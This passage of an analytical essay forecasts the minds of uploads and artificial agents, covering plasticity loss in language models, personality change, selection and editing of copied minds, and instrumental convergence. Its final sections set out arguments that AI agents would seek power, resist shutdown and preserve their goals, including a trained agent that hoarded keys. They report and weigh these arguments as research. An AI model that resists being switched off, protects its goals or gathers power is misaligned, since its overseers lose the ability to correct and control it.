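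Dohare and colleagues found ways to prevent the loss. One was to penalize large connection strengths during training, which let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks on the pictures. The best was *continual backpropagation*, an algorithm that resets a tiny proportion of the network's least-used units to random values at each step. They concluded that the usual training methods can't prevent the loss by themselves, but that the problem is not inherent in artificial networks.

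*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments switched abruptly from one task to the next, which seldom happens in the real world. Networks lost less plasticity when the tasks changed gradually, and making an abrupt change artificially gradual also reduced the loss. This suggests that an upload living through centuries of slow change would lose less plasticity than one restarted after a long time in storage.

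Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested networks of the kind behind chatbots. They trained eight models of different sizes on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, one after another, and repeated the sequence up to 48 times. After each round, they took a copy of the model, measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese, and threw the copy away. The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each round, because knowing more languages helped. Eventually, all the models began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million adjustable connections, began to slow down after the first round, and one with 83 million only after the seventh.

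The effects were small. The largest model, with 314 million connections, improved by a little over 1.5 per cent before the trend reversed. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found signs of lost plasticity when they trained models on all the languages mixed together, so abrupt changes cannot be the only cause. The models lost plasticity even though their training already pushed connection strengths mildly towards small values, much like the penalty that had helped Dohare's networks. The researchers found several changes that accompanied the loss, including dormant units, but they did not find one cause that explained it or a way to fix it.

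They also found that the loss appeared later in larger models, though doubling the size less than doubled the delay. A human brain, which has something like a hundred trillion synapses, would last for a very long time if this trend held, but it is several hundred thousand times larger than any network they tested and learns by different rules.

These experiments show that a mind can become rigid even if its hardware doesn't decay, but not that a brain model would. To predict that, we would need to know whether brains share the mechanism. Brains constantly make and lose synapses, which might have the same effect as the random resets. The best-performing remedy could also harm an upload. Resetting rarely used units does little damage to a picture classifier, but in a person those units might hold the only memory of a dead parent's voice.

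The method of testing would carry over well. An upload's owner could copy it every ten subjective years and see how long the copy took to learn a new language, which would reveal a decline long before the upload noticed it. (Throwing away the copy afterwards would be harder to justify than with a language model.)

### Six decades of personality change

Experience might change what a mind is like, as well as how fast it learns. Psychologists have followed some people's personalities for decades, usually with questionnaires about traits such as emotional stability (how calm people are), conscientiousness and sociability. They express changes in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people differ from each other. Someone one standard deviation above average in emotional stability is calmer than about 84 per cent of people.

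Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) combined many such studies and found that emotional stability changed more over people's lives than the other traits they looked at, and that it mostly went up. An earlier synthesis by Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006) found that traits changed most between the ages of 20 and 40, and that even the largest changes added up to about one standard deviation over a lifetime. People also tend to keep their position relative to others of the same age. Bleidorn and colleagues found that this consistency increases until early adulthood and then stays about the same.

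It is tempting to continue these trends to age 500. Suppose that a trait rises by 0.6 standard deviations between the ages of 20 and 80. If it rises in a straight line, it goes up by 0.01 a year, and by age 500 it will have risen by 4.8. But it might instead level off, in which case the change *t* years after age 20 could follow

d(t) = A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where *A* is the most the trait will ever change and τ, the *time constant*, is the time it takes to get about 63 per cent of the way there. The table compares the straight line with two levelling curves, all of which pass through 0.6 at age 80.

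| | Change by age 50 | By age 80 | By age 200 | By age 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Levels off, time constant 400 years | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 3.01 |
| Levels off, time constant 40 years | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

If calmness increases with age but soon levels off, a typical 500-year-old would be calmer than about 78 per cent of today's twenty-year-olds, as many people we know are. If it keeps increasing at a constant rate, she would be calmer than all but about one in a million of them, which would make her unlike almost anyone who has ever lived.

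Data from ordinary lives may not be enough to show which curve is right. A study that tested 100 people at each age would have a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations, as large as the biggest gap between the straight line and the fast levelling curve before age 80. A study with 10,000 people at each age could separate those two, and since people seem to change most before 40, its results would probably fit the levelling curve better. Even that study could not distinguish the straight line from the slow curve, because they differ by only 0.01 at age 50, though they are 1.8 standard deviations apart by age 500. The straight line would have to stop somewhere, if only because a questionnaire has a highest possible score.

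Knowing why people change would help more than a larger sample. If young adults become calmer because their brains finish maturing, the change happens once, and an upload of a forty-year-old will already have gone through it. If they become calmer because they take on jobs and families, the change may level off only because most people have settled down by 40. Someone who started a new kind of life every fifty years might keep changing for as long as she did so.

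Averages can also hide large changes in individuals. Suppose that people's scores on a trait correlate at 0.8 with their scores ten years earlier, and that each decade's change depends only on where they were at its start. The correlation would then be about 0.26 after sixty years and practically zero after 480. The average 500-year-old might be much like the average twenty-year-old, but a particular upload would be no more like its original than a stranger is. If part of each person's character never changes, the correlation would eventually stop falling. A long study could measure the correlation over sixty years, so researchers can learn something about this without waiting centuries.

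### Whether an endless life must become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life would instead become tedious. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life that has kept her at 42 for 300 years. At 342, she is bored and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

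Williams argued that her boredom was no accident. Some desires, such as wanting to eat, depend on our being alive. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. He called these *categorical desires*. A person's character determines which ones she can have. If her character stays the same forever, everything that could matter to her will eventually have happened. If it keeps changing so that new things can matter, she may not have much reason now to look forward to that life, because the person enjoying it would have so little in common with her. He concluded that in either case she should not want to live forever.

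John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked *repeatable* pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer. People go back to these for decades, provided they leave enough time in between, and Fischer saw no reason why they should ever have to stop. Other pleasures are *self-exhausting*. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove to herself that she can has no reason to climb it again.

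In *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2017) ask which activities very long-lived minds would not find boring. They argue that humans get two kinds of fun from turning information into knowledge, one from its novelty and the other from the process. A mind that runs out of novelties it can understand might still enjoy the process.

In 2009, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew on psychological research to conclude that Williams had not shown that boredom was unavoidable. They distinguished *situational* boredom, which ends when a dull situation changes, from *habitual* boredom, a lasting lack of interest in almost everything. Makropulos has habitual boredom, but the research they cited connects it with characteristics of the bored person, such as difficulty paying attention, and not with having had the same experiences too many times.

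The research counts against the idea that repetition is the usual cause of Makropulos's condition. It cannot rule out that 300 years of repetition would cause it, because nobody in the studies had lived that long. The personality data have the same gap.

Much of the dispute is empirical, though philosophers have conducted most of it. Whether character stays fixed over centuries, and whether a fixed character can run out of things to care about, are questions for psychologists. Fischer's claim that some pleasures recover fully between repetitions could be false even if it seems true for seventy years. If a favourite piece of music lost one thousandth of its charm each year, 95 per cent would remain after fifty years and a listener would hardly notice the loss, but only 37 per cent would remain after a thousand years. Forgetting would counteract this, since a woman who has not heard a symphony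 for two centuries might find it new. Whether I have reason to want a future in which my character has completely changed is a philosophical question that no experiment could settle.

One can predict how such a mind would behave without answering that last question. If Williams is right about fixed characters, very old minds that do not change should show less and less interest in anything, and some may choose to stop existing. If he is wrong, they should keep returning to much the same pleasures.

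A long life could bring madness as well as boredom, and Hanson's worry about madness applies even if experience doesn't cause it. Suppose that a mind has a one in a thousand chance each year of falling into a lasting depression or delusion, whatever its age. If it never recovers, the chance that it has become ill is about 4 per cent after 40 years and 63 per cent after 1,000. But if one in ten of those affected recovers each year, only about 1 per cent of such minds will be ill at any given time, even after a million years. A very old mind's prospects may depend less on how often it breaks down than on whether it can recover or somebody has kept a younger backup.

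## How selection and editing would shape uploaded minds

An owner who can replace a broken-down upload with a younger backup can also choose whom to copy. *Selection* occurs when some minds leave more copies or survive longer than others, so that their traits become common. If copying is cheap, selection could make the typical upload very different from the typical human, even if every copy starts with its original's character. A forecaster who reasons this way starts by asking who will leave the most copies, rather than what the average person is like.

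### From cheap copies to low wages

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She may agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. If lawyers earn enough, she may agree even to a copy that starts out in debt for its own hardware. Lawyers who think like this will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest income they consider acceptable.

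Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year and three equally good ones become uploads. Each will copy herself as long as every copy can earn a certain minimum: $60,000 for Anna, $20,000 for Bela and $2,000 for Chloe. At first all three make copies, and the growing number of lawyers drives wages down. Anna stops when the wage falls to $60,000 and Bela at $20,000, but Chloe continues until it reaches $2,000. By then, most of the lawyers still willing to practise are copies of Chloe, so the typical lawyer accepts $2,000 a year even though no one has become willing to work for less.

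Wages fall this far only if several people are like Chloe. If she is the only one, her copies could agree to stop multiplying while the wage is just under $20,000. In a book passage on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. Wages should then fall to near the full cost of an upload's hardware.

Selection also acts on ordinary humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If such a group began as a millionth of the population, everyone else had two children per couple, and all children kept their parents' values, it would take about nine generations to equal the rest in number. An upload whose copies doubled in number every month would take 20 months, and copies inherit values far more reliably than children do.

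Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, the winners would be uploads whose values led them to earn the best long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies. Uploads that were shy about copying would lose out, and those that made copies just because they liked having them would eventually lose out too. The survivors would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest desire to lose, though children would usually be a poor investment compared with copies of adults.

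In Hanson's book, uploads work most of the time because they earn little more than they need to live. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether that means 50 per cent more or 1 per cent more. Suppose an upload is awake for 16 hours a day. If working every waking hour would pay 50 per cent more than its hardware costs, it can take more than five hours off each day and still cover that cost. At 1 per cent more, it can take off less than ten minutes.

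Poverty would also make Anna work long hours, so this prediction does not depend on selection alone. Hanson says at Overcoming Bias that most of the changes in values he considers come from changes in income.

### Copies that last an afternoon

Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Most would also be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire.

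Alexander's review at Slate Star Codex explains why employers would want copies of uploaded minds. A surgeon's copy could start work rested, operate until it got tired, and then be replaced by another copy of the same rested surgeon. Or an upload could spend every day on holiday and make a thousand copies each morning, each of which would work for a day and then end. Every copy would remember a life of constant holidays, although 99.9 per cent of the upload's instances would be working at any given time.

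Most people might refuse to let an employer delete them after a day's work, but the few who accepted could fill all such jobs. Suppose one upload in a hundred accepts and makes 1,000 copies each morning. There would then be 1,001 uploads who accept for every 99 who refuse, and a survey that day would find that 91 per cent of uploads were comfortable with deletion.

The Reason review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* suggests that copies would probably resist being ended after a shift, since each would be a fully aware person. Some probably would, because agreeing in the morning to be ended is easier than facing it that evening. But if one surgeon's copies pleaded for their lives after every shift, the hospital would soon switch to copies of a different surgeon.

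### The best of a million

How far selection moves a population depends on how choosy the buyers are and what they want. Suppose an employer measures the productivity of a million candidates and copies the best one. If productivity follows a normal distribution, the winner will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The employer also gets all her other traits. If one of them, *Y*, has a correlation of ρ with productivity, *X*, and the two follow a joint normal distribution, its expected value in someone with productivity *x* is

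E(Y | X = x) = ρx

where both traits are in standard deviations from the mean. If docility has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, the winner's expected docility is 0.2 × 4.9, or about 1 standard deviation above average.

This is an average over many such searches. In any one search, the winner has about a one in six chance of being *less* docile than the average person. If copies of one lawyer fill the whole profession, its character depends on what that lawyer happens to be like. A forecast about the average of several hundred originals is safer.

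Widening the search from a million candidates to a billion has little effect on docility. The best of a billion would be about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, but expected docility would rise only from 1.0 to 1.2 standard deviations. The buyer's criteria matter much more, as the table shows for the best of a million.

| What the employer selects for | Correlation between the traits | Expected productivity | Expected docility |
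|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity only | 0.2 | +4.9 | +1.0 |
| Productivity only | −0.2 | +4.9 | −1.0 |
| Both equally | 0.2 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Both equally | −0.2 | +3.1 | +3.1 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Caplan expects employers to copy robot-like people, whom he described at Econlib as humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answers that research on hiring and on slavery doesn't put much emphasis on docility. Psychologists associate docility most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) consider whom to upload first if the aim is safety. They would look for a volunteer who is passive, dislikes conflict, cares about other people's welfare and has been satisfied with life for a long time.

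The correlation between docility and productivity may not hold among extremely productive people. In a study of 500 workers, the most productive will typically be about three standard deviations above average, so the study provides no direct evidence about anyone at 4.9 standard deviations. Perhaps docile workers do well because they follow procedures, while the best workers invent new ones. The correlation could then be negative among the most productive people even though it was positive in the study.

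### Loyal groups of copies

Some dispositions might spread because they help a whole group of copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls a group of related uploads a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save the state of an upload when it was most alert, run copies of it for short tasks, and delete each copy after its task. It could also try thousands of teaching methods on identical copies and keep only the one that learned best. Uploads that cared mainly about their own survival would resist being deleted, so loyal groups would get more work out of the same hardware and could outbid other groups for it.

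Some people may already have attitudes that would lead them to accept deletion as uploads. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country. Even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would want them to be loyal to each other. If she cared equally about two future copies, she wouldn't want one to gain a little by making the other lose a lot.

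Loyalty would also be unusually easy to test. If 1,000 copies of the same saved upload face a staged bribe and none of them takes it, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of another copy taking a similar bribe is below about 0.3 per cent. This does not guarantee that a copy would resist a different temptation, or that it would stay loyal if years in the job changed its values. Shulman suggests that copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had diverged.

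Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that repeatedly returning a group of copies to a single version and making them more loyal would have serious drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version would innovate less. Evolution has also had a long time to make humans good at working in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. He thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits, since an upload can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

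The two agree that copies with the same training would cooperate more easily, and disagree mainly about scale. Shulman's argument is convincing for a job that takes an afternoon and requires no lasting memory. It is weaker for the armies and bureaucracies he imagines, in which billions of copies share one saved state. Someone would have to keep updating that state as the world changed, and each update could change the copies' loyalties.

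### What competition might remove

Selection for loyalty would at least favor a trait humans admire, but competition might remove much of what they value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen. In one scenario, uploads save effort by buying arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialized modules, until no complete human-like mind remains. In the other, the minds are still complete and conscious, but the most competitive ones do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom presents these as possibilities, to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things humans value.

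Humour, music and parties might not survive among uploads, even though humans have always had them. Bostrom suggests that they evolved partly as signals of qualities that are hard to observe, such as mental fitness or the quality of one's allies. Many such displays in nature help animals attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying and wouldn't need mates. An upload could also prove its abilities by letting an auditor inspect its mind, which might take less effort than being charming. It would start with the sense of humour of the person it was copied from, but funny uploads might no longer have an advantage over humourless ones.

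Uploads that lose this competition could become rare without dying out, which is a very different prediction from extinction. Suppose that playful and single-minded uploads start with equal wealth, and that the wealth of the playful grows by 9 per cent a year while that of the single-minded grows by 10 per cent. After 500 years, the playful uploads will own only about 1 per cent of the total, but they will be vastly richer than when they started. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster because of the lost opportunity, and he doubts that the playful could protect their property forever.

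### Minds that someone has altered

Selection can only choose among people who exist, but editing could produce minds unlike any of them. In 1994, Hanson expected that someone would try to change uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, if this worked, and could repeat each experiment from an identical starting point. But he suspected that human values varied enough to make this unnecessary. His later book considers some minor "tweaks", such as one that suppresses sexual desire.

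Alexander thinks editing could change uploaded minds more than Hanson predicts. He points out that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire. With an upload, a technician could apply the effect of a stimulant to one small region of the brain, ignore side effects on the body, and restore a backup if the mind broke down. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies. He also complains that Hanson never mentions *wireheading*, the direct control of the brain's reward centres, which employers could use to keep workers focused. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and one with no people.

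In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander values leisure so highly that he cannot see people focused on their work as human. Hanson finds this ironic because Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person employers would want to copy. This may be a fair point about people who love their work, but Alexander was describing minds that someone had made incapable of caring about anything else. Hanson's argument is also about what such lives are worth, so it doesn't show that employers would refrain from editing minds.

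Hanson's other argument, which does bear on the forecast, is that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and a wandering mind may notice a problem that nobody was looking for. Love, sex and office politics help people form relationships, and workers who neglect these often lose out to workers who don't. An employer who removed these habits might end up with a worse worker.

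That argument is good for a manager who deals with the same colleagues for years, but much weaker for a copy that checks one contract and stops existing at the end of the workday. Hanson expects most uploads to be short-lived copies of this kind.

Editing could also spread even if nearly every edit failed. Shulman expects most alterations to leave uploads impaired or mentally ill, but an employer could delete the failures and copy a success as often as she liked. If one edit in 10,000 raised output by 1 per cent, a laboratory that tried 50,000 edits would expect to find five. In a market where workers earn only 1 per cent more than their hardware costs, each would double the margin. Edited minds would therefore probably become common if the law permitted them. Their psychology is harder to predict, because nobody knows which edits would succeed, and each successful edit would make studies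 of unedited humans a poorer guide.

### Threats or ordinary incentives

Caplan argues at Econlib that owners could control uploads without editing them. In his view, most people would not regard uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. The first owners could also choose docile people to copy. Owners of human slaves had to be careful with punishments because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner of uploads could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten later copies with horrible pain if they did worse. Caplan expects a large majority of uploads to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

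Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether history shows that terror can make workers productive. In an earlier exchange at Econlib, Hanson observed that slaves in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were not known for their productivity. Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, not to maximize output. Caplan's own example, Stalin's nuclear scientists, is not clear evidence that terror works, because they also received money, honours and good housing.

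Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and found that owners relied on pain and close control mainly for simple work, such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs could make more of their own decisions, and some could earn money and eventually buy their freedom. Since he expects most uploads to have complex jobs, he thinks owners would seldom gain from full control.

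Hanson's review contains at least one error. He wrote that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) gives figures for Southern states ranging from 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. These figures weaken Hanson's claim that slaves were usually a minority, and they show that slavery can dominate a society if the law supports it. They do not affect his distinction between simple and complex work.

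Hanson also told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. Suppose an upload's hardware costs $1,000 a year and a free upload will do the same work for $1,010. Owning a slave then saves only $10 a year. But if threats made the slave 5 per cent more productive, the owner would gain about another $50. So the dispute depends almost entirely on how threats affect output.

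Threats work only if the owner can tell when a slave is slacking. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Econlib, doubted that human owners could tell when the work was complex. If an owner checks once a day, an upload running at a thousand times human speed will go nearly three subjective years between checks. The owner could appoint fast uploads as supervisors, but would then have to find out whether the supervisors were slacking.

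In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment or victims of murder. That would limit whom the first owners could choose, but it would offer less protection later. Hanson admits that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved upload could fill every slave job in the economy.

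For creative work, the evidence favours Hanson, though it comes from humans who had not been selected for how they respond to fear. Owners of uploads could settle the question quickly by threatening one copy, paying another and comparing their work. The answer would affect many of Hanson's smaller predictions. Hanson asked Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same notes, and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that uploads would be literally like robots.

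### How far selection would go

Selection arguments are most reliable about the direction of change. If many uploads compete for work and can copy themselves freely, willingness to accept low pay and short lives should become more common than among humans. This holds whether employers prefer Caplan's docile workers or Hanson's talented ones, because willing uploads leave more copies in both cases. The arguments are much less informative about the size of the change. In the best-of-a-million example, expected docility ranged from 1 standard deviation below the human average to nearly 4 above it, depending on two unknowns.

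Law or custom could also stop the process at almost any point. In 1994, Hanson expected strong political opposition and thought governments might ban uploading or restrict copying. He advised them to tax uploads instead and to compensate people who lost out. He warned that a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country developed them. He told Gizmodo that a higher minimum wage would make businesses more eager to evade it by using hidden copies.

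Shulman likewise expects competition between countries to weaken such rules. If an economy of self-sacrificing uploads could double in size within weeks, countries that banned them would soon fall behind. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, could control evolution. For example, it could tax single-minded uploads and subsidize playful ones.

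These arguments assume that breaking the rules brings a large advantage and that rivals can exploit it before anyone stops them. Caplan does not believe that an upload economy would grow nearly so fast. Law and force have also ended a profitable labour system before. Hanson himself thinks that the threat of pain probably made slaves on American plantations produce more, but the United States still abolished slavery after fighting a civil war.

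## Predicting minds that share no ancestry with humans

Unlike an upload, however heavily edited, an alien or a machine designed from scratch would not descend from a human brain. Sober's argument from common ancestry does not apply to such minds, so we need another reason to expect them to share any of our traits.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on what he called the space of possible minds. He wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman expected many boundaries and proposed describing each kind of mind by what it can and cannot do. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, takes the space to include extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence we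 might build.

Sloman wanted to explore the space of possible minds, but other writers have treated its size as a reason for pessimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences, that all humans fit into a tiny dot in this space. Two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells share some ancient machinery. He therefore thinks that "What will AIs do?" is a trick question.

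Humans share complex mental machinery because of the way it evolves. If a piece of that machinery needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the complete set. Complex machinery instead evolves one gene at a time, and each new gene spreads once nearly everyone has the genes it depends on. Almost all people therefore have the same basic emotions, though they differ in height and temper. Alignment Forum's *Mind Design Space* (2009) points out that we can safely assume a stranger gets angry and speaks a language. These traits come from the conditions our ancestors lived in, and a random alien or AI need not have them.

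### From counting minds to meeting one

Yudkowsky considers every mind that one could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be as many as two to the trillionth power of them, and a claim about all minds is false if even one is an exception. He advises us not to say that all minds do something, or that none do. This is good advice, but most forecasts are about minds that somebody might actually meet. For those, we need to know how probable each mind is:

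P(T) = Σ_m P(m) T(m)

Here P(m) is the probability that the mind we meet is *m*, and T(m) is 1 if *m* has the trait in question and 0 if it does not. A large number of possible minds does not by itself make the trait's probability, P(T), high or low. Nearly every book in a library makes sense because a person wrote it, even though nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it, changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeating this forever. These minds could all have the same fears and ambitions, so we learn little about the psychology of minds from knowing that there are infinitely many.

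The most numerous minds can also be very improbable. Suppose we think of minds as programs and give each program of *n* bits a probability of 2^(−2n). There are 2^n programs of that length, so together they have a probability of 2^(−n). All the programs longer than 20 bits then have a combined probability of about one in a million, even though almost every program is longer than that. (Twenty bits are far too few for a mind, and nobody knows the right probabilities for aliens.)

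How likely a mind is to have a particular goal depends on what produces it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an artificial agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The researchers had not intended this, but it was hardly a random choice from all possible goals, and someone who knew how they had trained the agent might have predicted it.

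We can't infer from the size of the space of possible minds whether the ones we meet will be strange or familiar. Yudkowsky is right that we can't predict an alien by imagining what we would do in its place. To predict it, we need to know something about how its mind came to exist or what problems it has to solve.

### Goals that help with other goals

An *instrumental goal* is something a mind wants because it helps it achieve its other goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that intelligent machines would want to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of π will get further if it survives and has more computers, and so will a machine that wants to draw a logo on the Moon. If this is true of most goals,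 we can predict something about a mind without knowing what it ultimately wants.

Bostrom's thesis is that survival and resources would help with most goals, and that most intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends gathering resources will delay the milk. Thorstad adds that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

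### What "most goals" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim about what agents will pursue, for simple artificial worlds called *Markov decision processes*. Each world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving every state a number.

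For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor, where it must choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. It chooses whatever gives the highest average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the off state and the three rooms, one to each. The off state gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot does best to stay on.

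Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as how well an agent that starts there can do, on average, across many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, V\* is the total reward that the best possible policy collects from *s* onwards, and E is the average over randomly chosen reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because the robot can pick the best of three rooms.

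*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proved that in many worlds with suitable symmetries, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that proportion to at least three quarters for one small world. It also suggested that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make immediate death the best outcome for the video-game character Pac-Man.

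These results assume that the agent finds the best possible policy, and Turner and colleagues left their extension to trained systems for later work. The results also depend on how much the agent values later rewards. If the robot cared only about the next step, it would compare the off state with the corridor itself, and a random reward function would be equally likely to favour either. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards. A robotic lawnmower company does not choose among these at random, and will probably look for a goal that lets the machine stop when its owner presses the button.

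### Survival without control

Gallow gets less encouraging results from assumptions that sound similar. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we expect every possible future to satisfy her equally well, and that each is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. He also assumes that learning how much she likes one future wouldn't change our expectations about the others. If Sia then faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are.

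A robot with randomly selected desires has a 50% chance of preferring to switch off if somebody else is going to put it in one of the three rooms at random. If it can choose its own room, it has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on, as before. Survival is attractive to the robot only because of the choices it can make afterwards.

Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards actions that give her more choices later, preserve her desires and leave less to chance. The tendency can be slight. In his illustration with three actions, the probability that Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance is 38 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the one that leaves most. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving her own mind. Improving herself might even leave more to chance, since she cannot foresee what a smarter Sia would choose.

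Gallow concludes that these tendencies support the fear that a superintelligence would destroy humanity only weakly, at best. Thorstad also thinks the leading arguments for this fear are inadequate, because a mind may want some power without wanting total control. Even if both are right, we can still predict that a mind that plans far ahead and can influence what happens to it will probably often try to stay in existence, unless surviving would mean giving up too much else it wants, or it wants to end.

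How often it will do so depends on what goals such minds have, which neither proof establishes. Gallow sets aside the objection that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a random desire. The objection is a good one, because trained machines and evolved aliens both get their goals from processes we can study.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational mind would keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler) argues that rationality does not require it to. Suppose a man training for a marathon takes a pill that removes his wish to run it. Afterwards he is not neglecting that goal, because he no longer has it. But before he takes the pill, he still wants to run, and he can see that taking it would make this less likely. A mind that looks ahead in this way will probably refuse such a change, whether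 or not rationality requires it to.

### Ideas that are hard to avoid

Minds may also resemble each other because they face the same problems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we will be able to talk to aliens who want to talk to us, because they will think in ways similar to ours. He gave two reasons.

Every mind has limited time, space and materials, and needs ways to keep track of them. If a scene has 50 features, each either present or absent, there are about a quadrillion possible combinations. A mind that took in each scene as an indivisible whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects solves this problem. The physicists James and Gregory Benford argue on the website Centauri Dreams that even aliens with armies of robots would have a finite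 number of them, and would have to decide which tasks were worth doing.

Minsky's other reason is that some ideas are much simpler than any alternative. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tried the simplest Turing machines, which are idealized computers that follow a short list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will soon come across arithmetic.

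A mind is also unlikely to find a system that is almost arithmetic, because small changes to arithmetic ruin all of it. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, and the numbers would be useless for counting sheep.

This argument is about probability, since simple ideas turn up early no matter how many complicated ones exist. But which programs count as simple depends partly on how they are written, and brains do not evolve by trying Turing machines in order. The Pirahã of the Amazon appear to have no words for exact numbers, so people can live intelligently without much arithmetic, although building a radio telescope without it would be nearly impossible.

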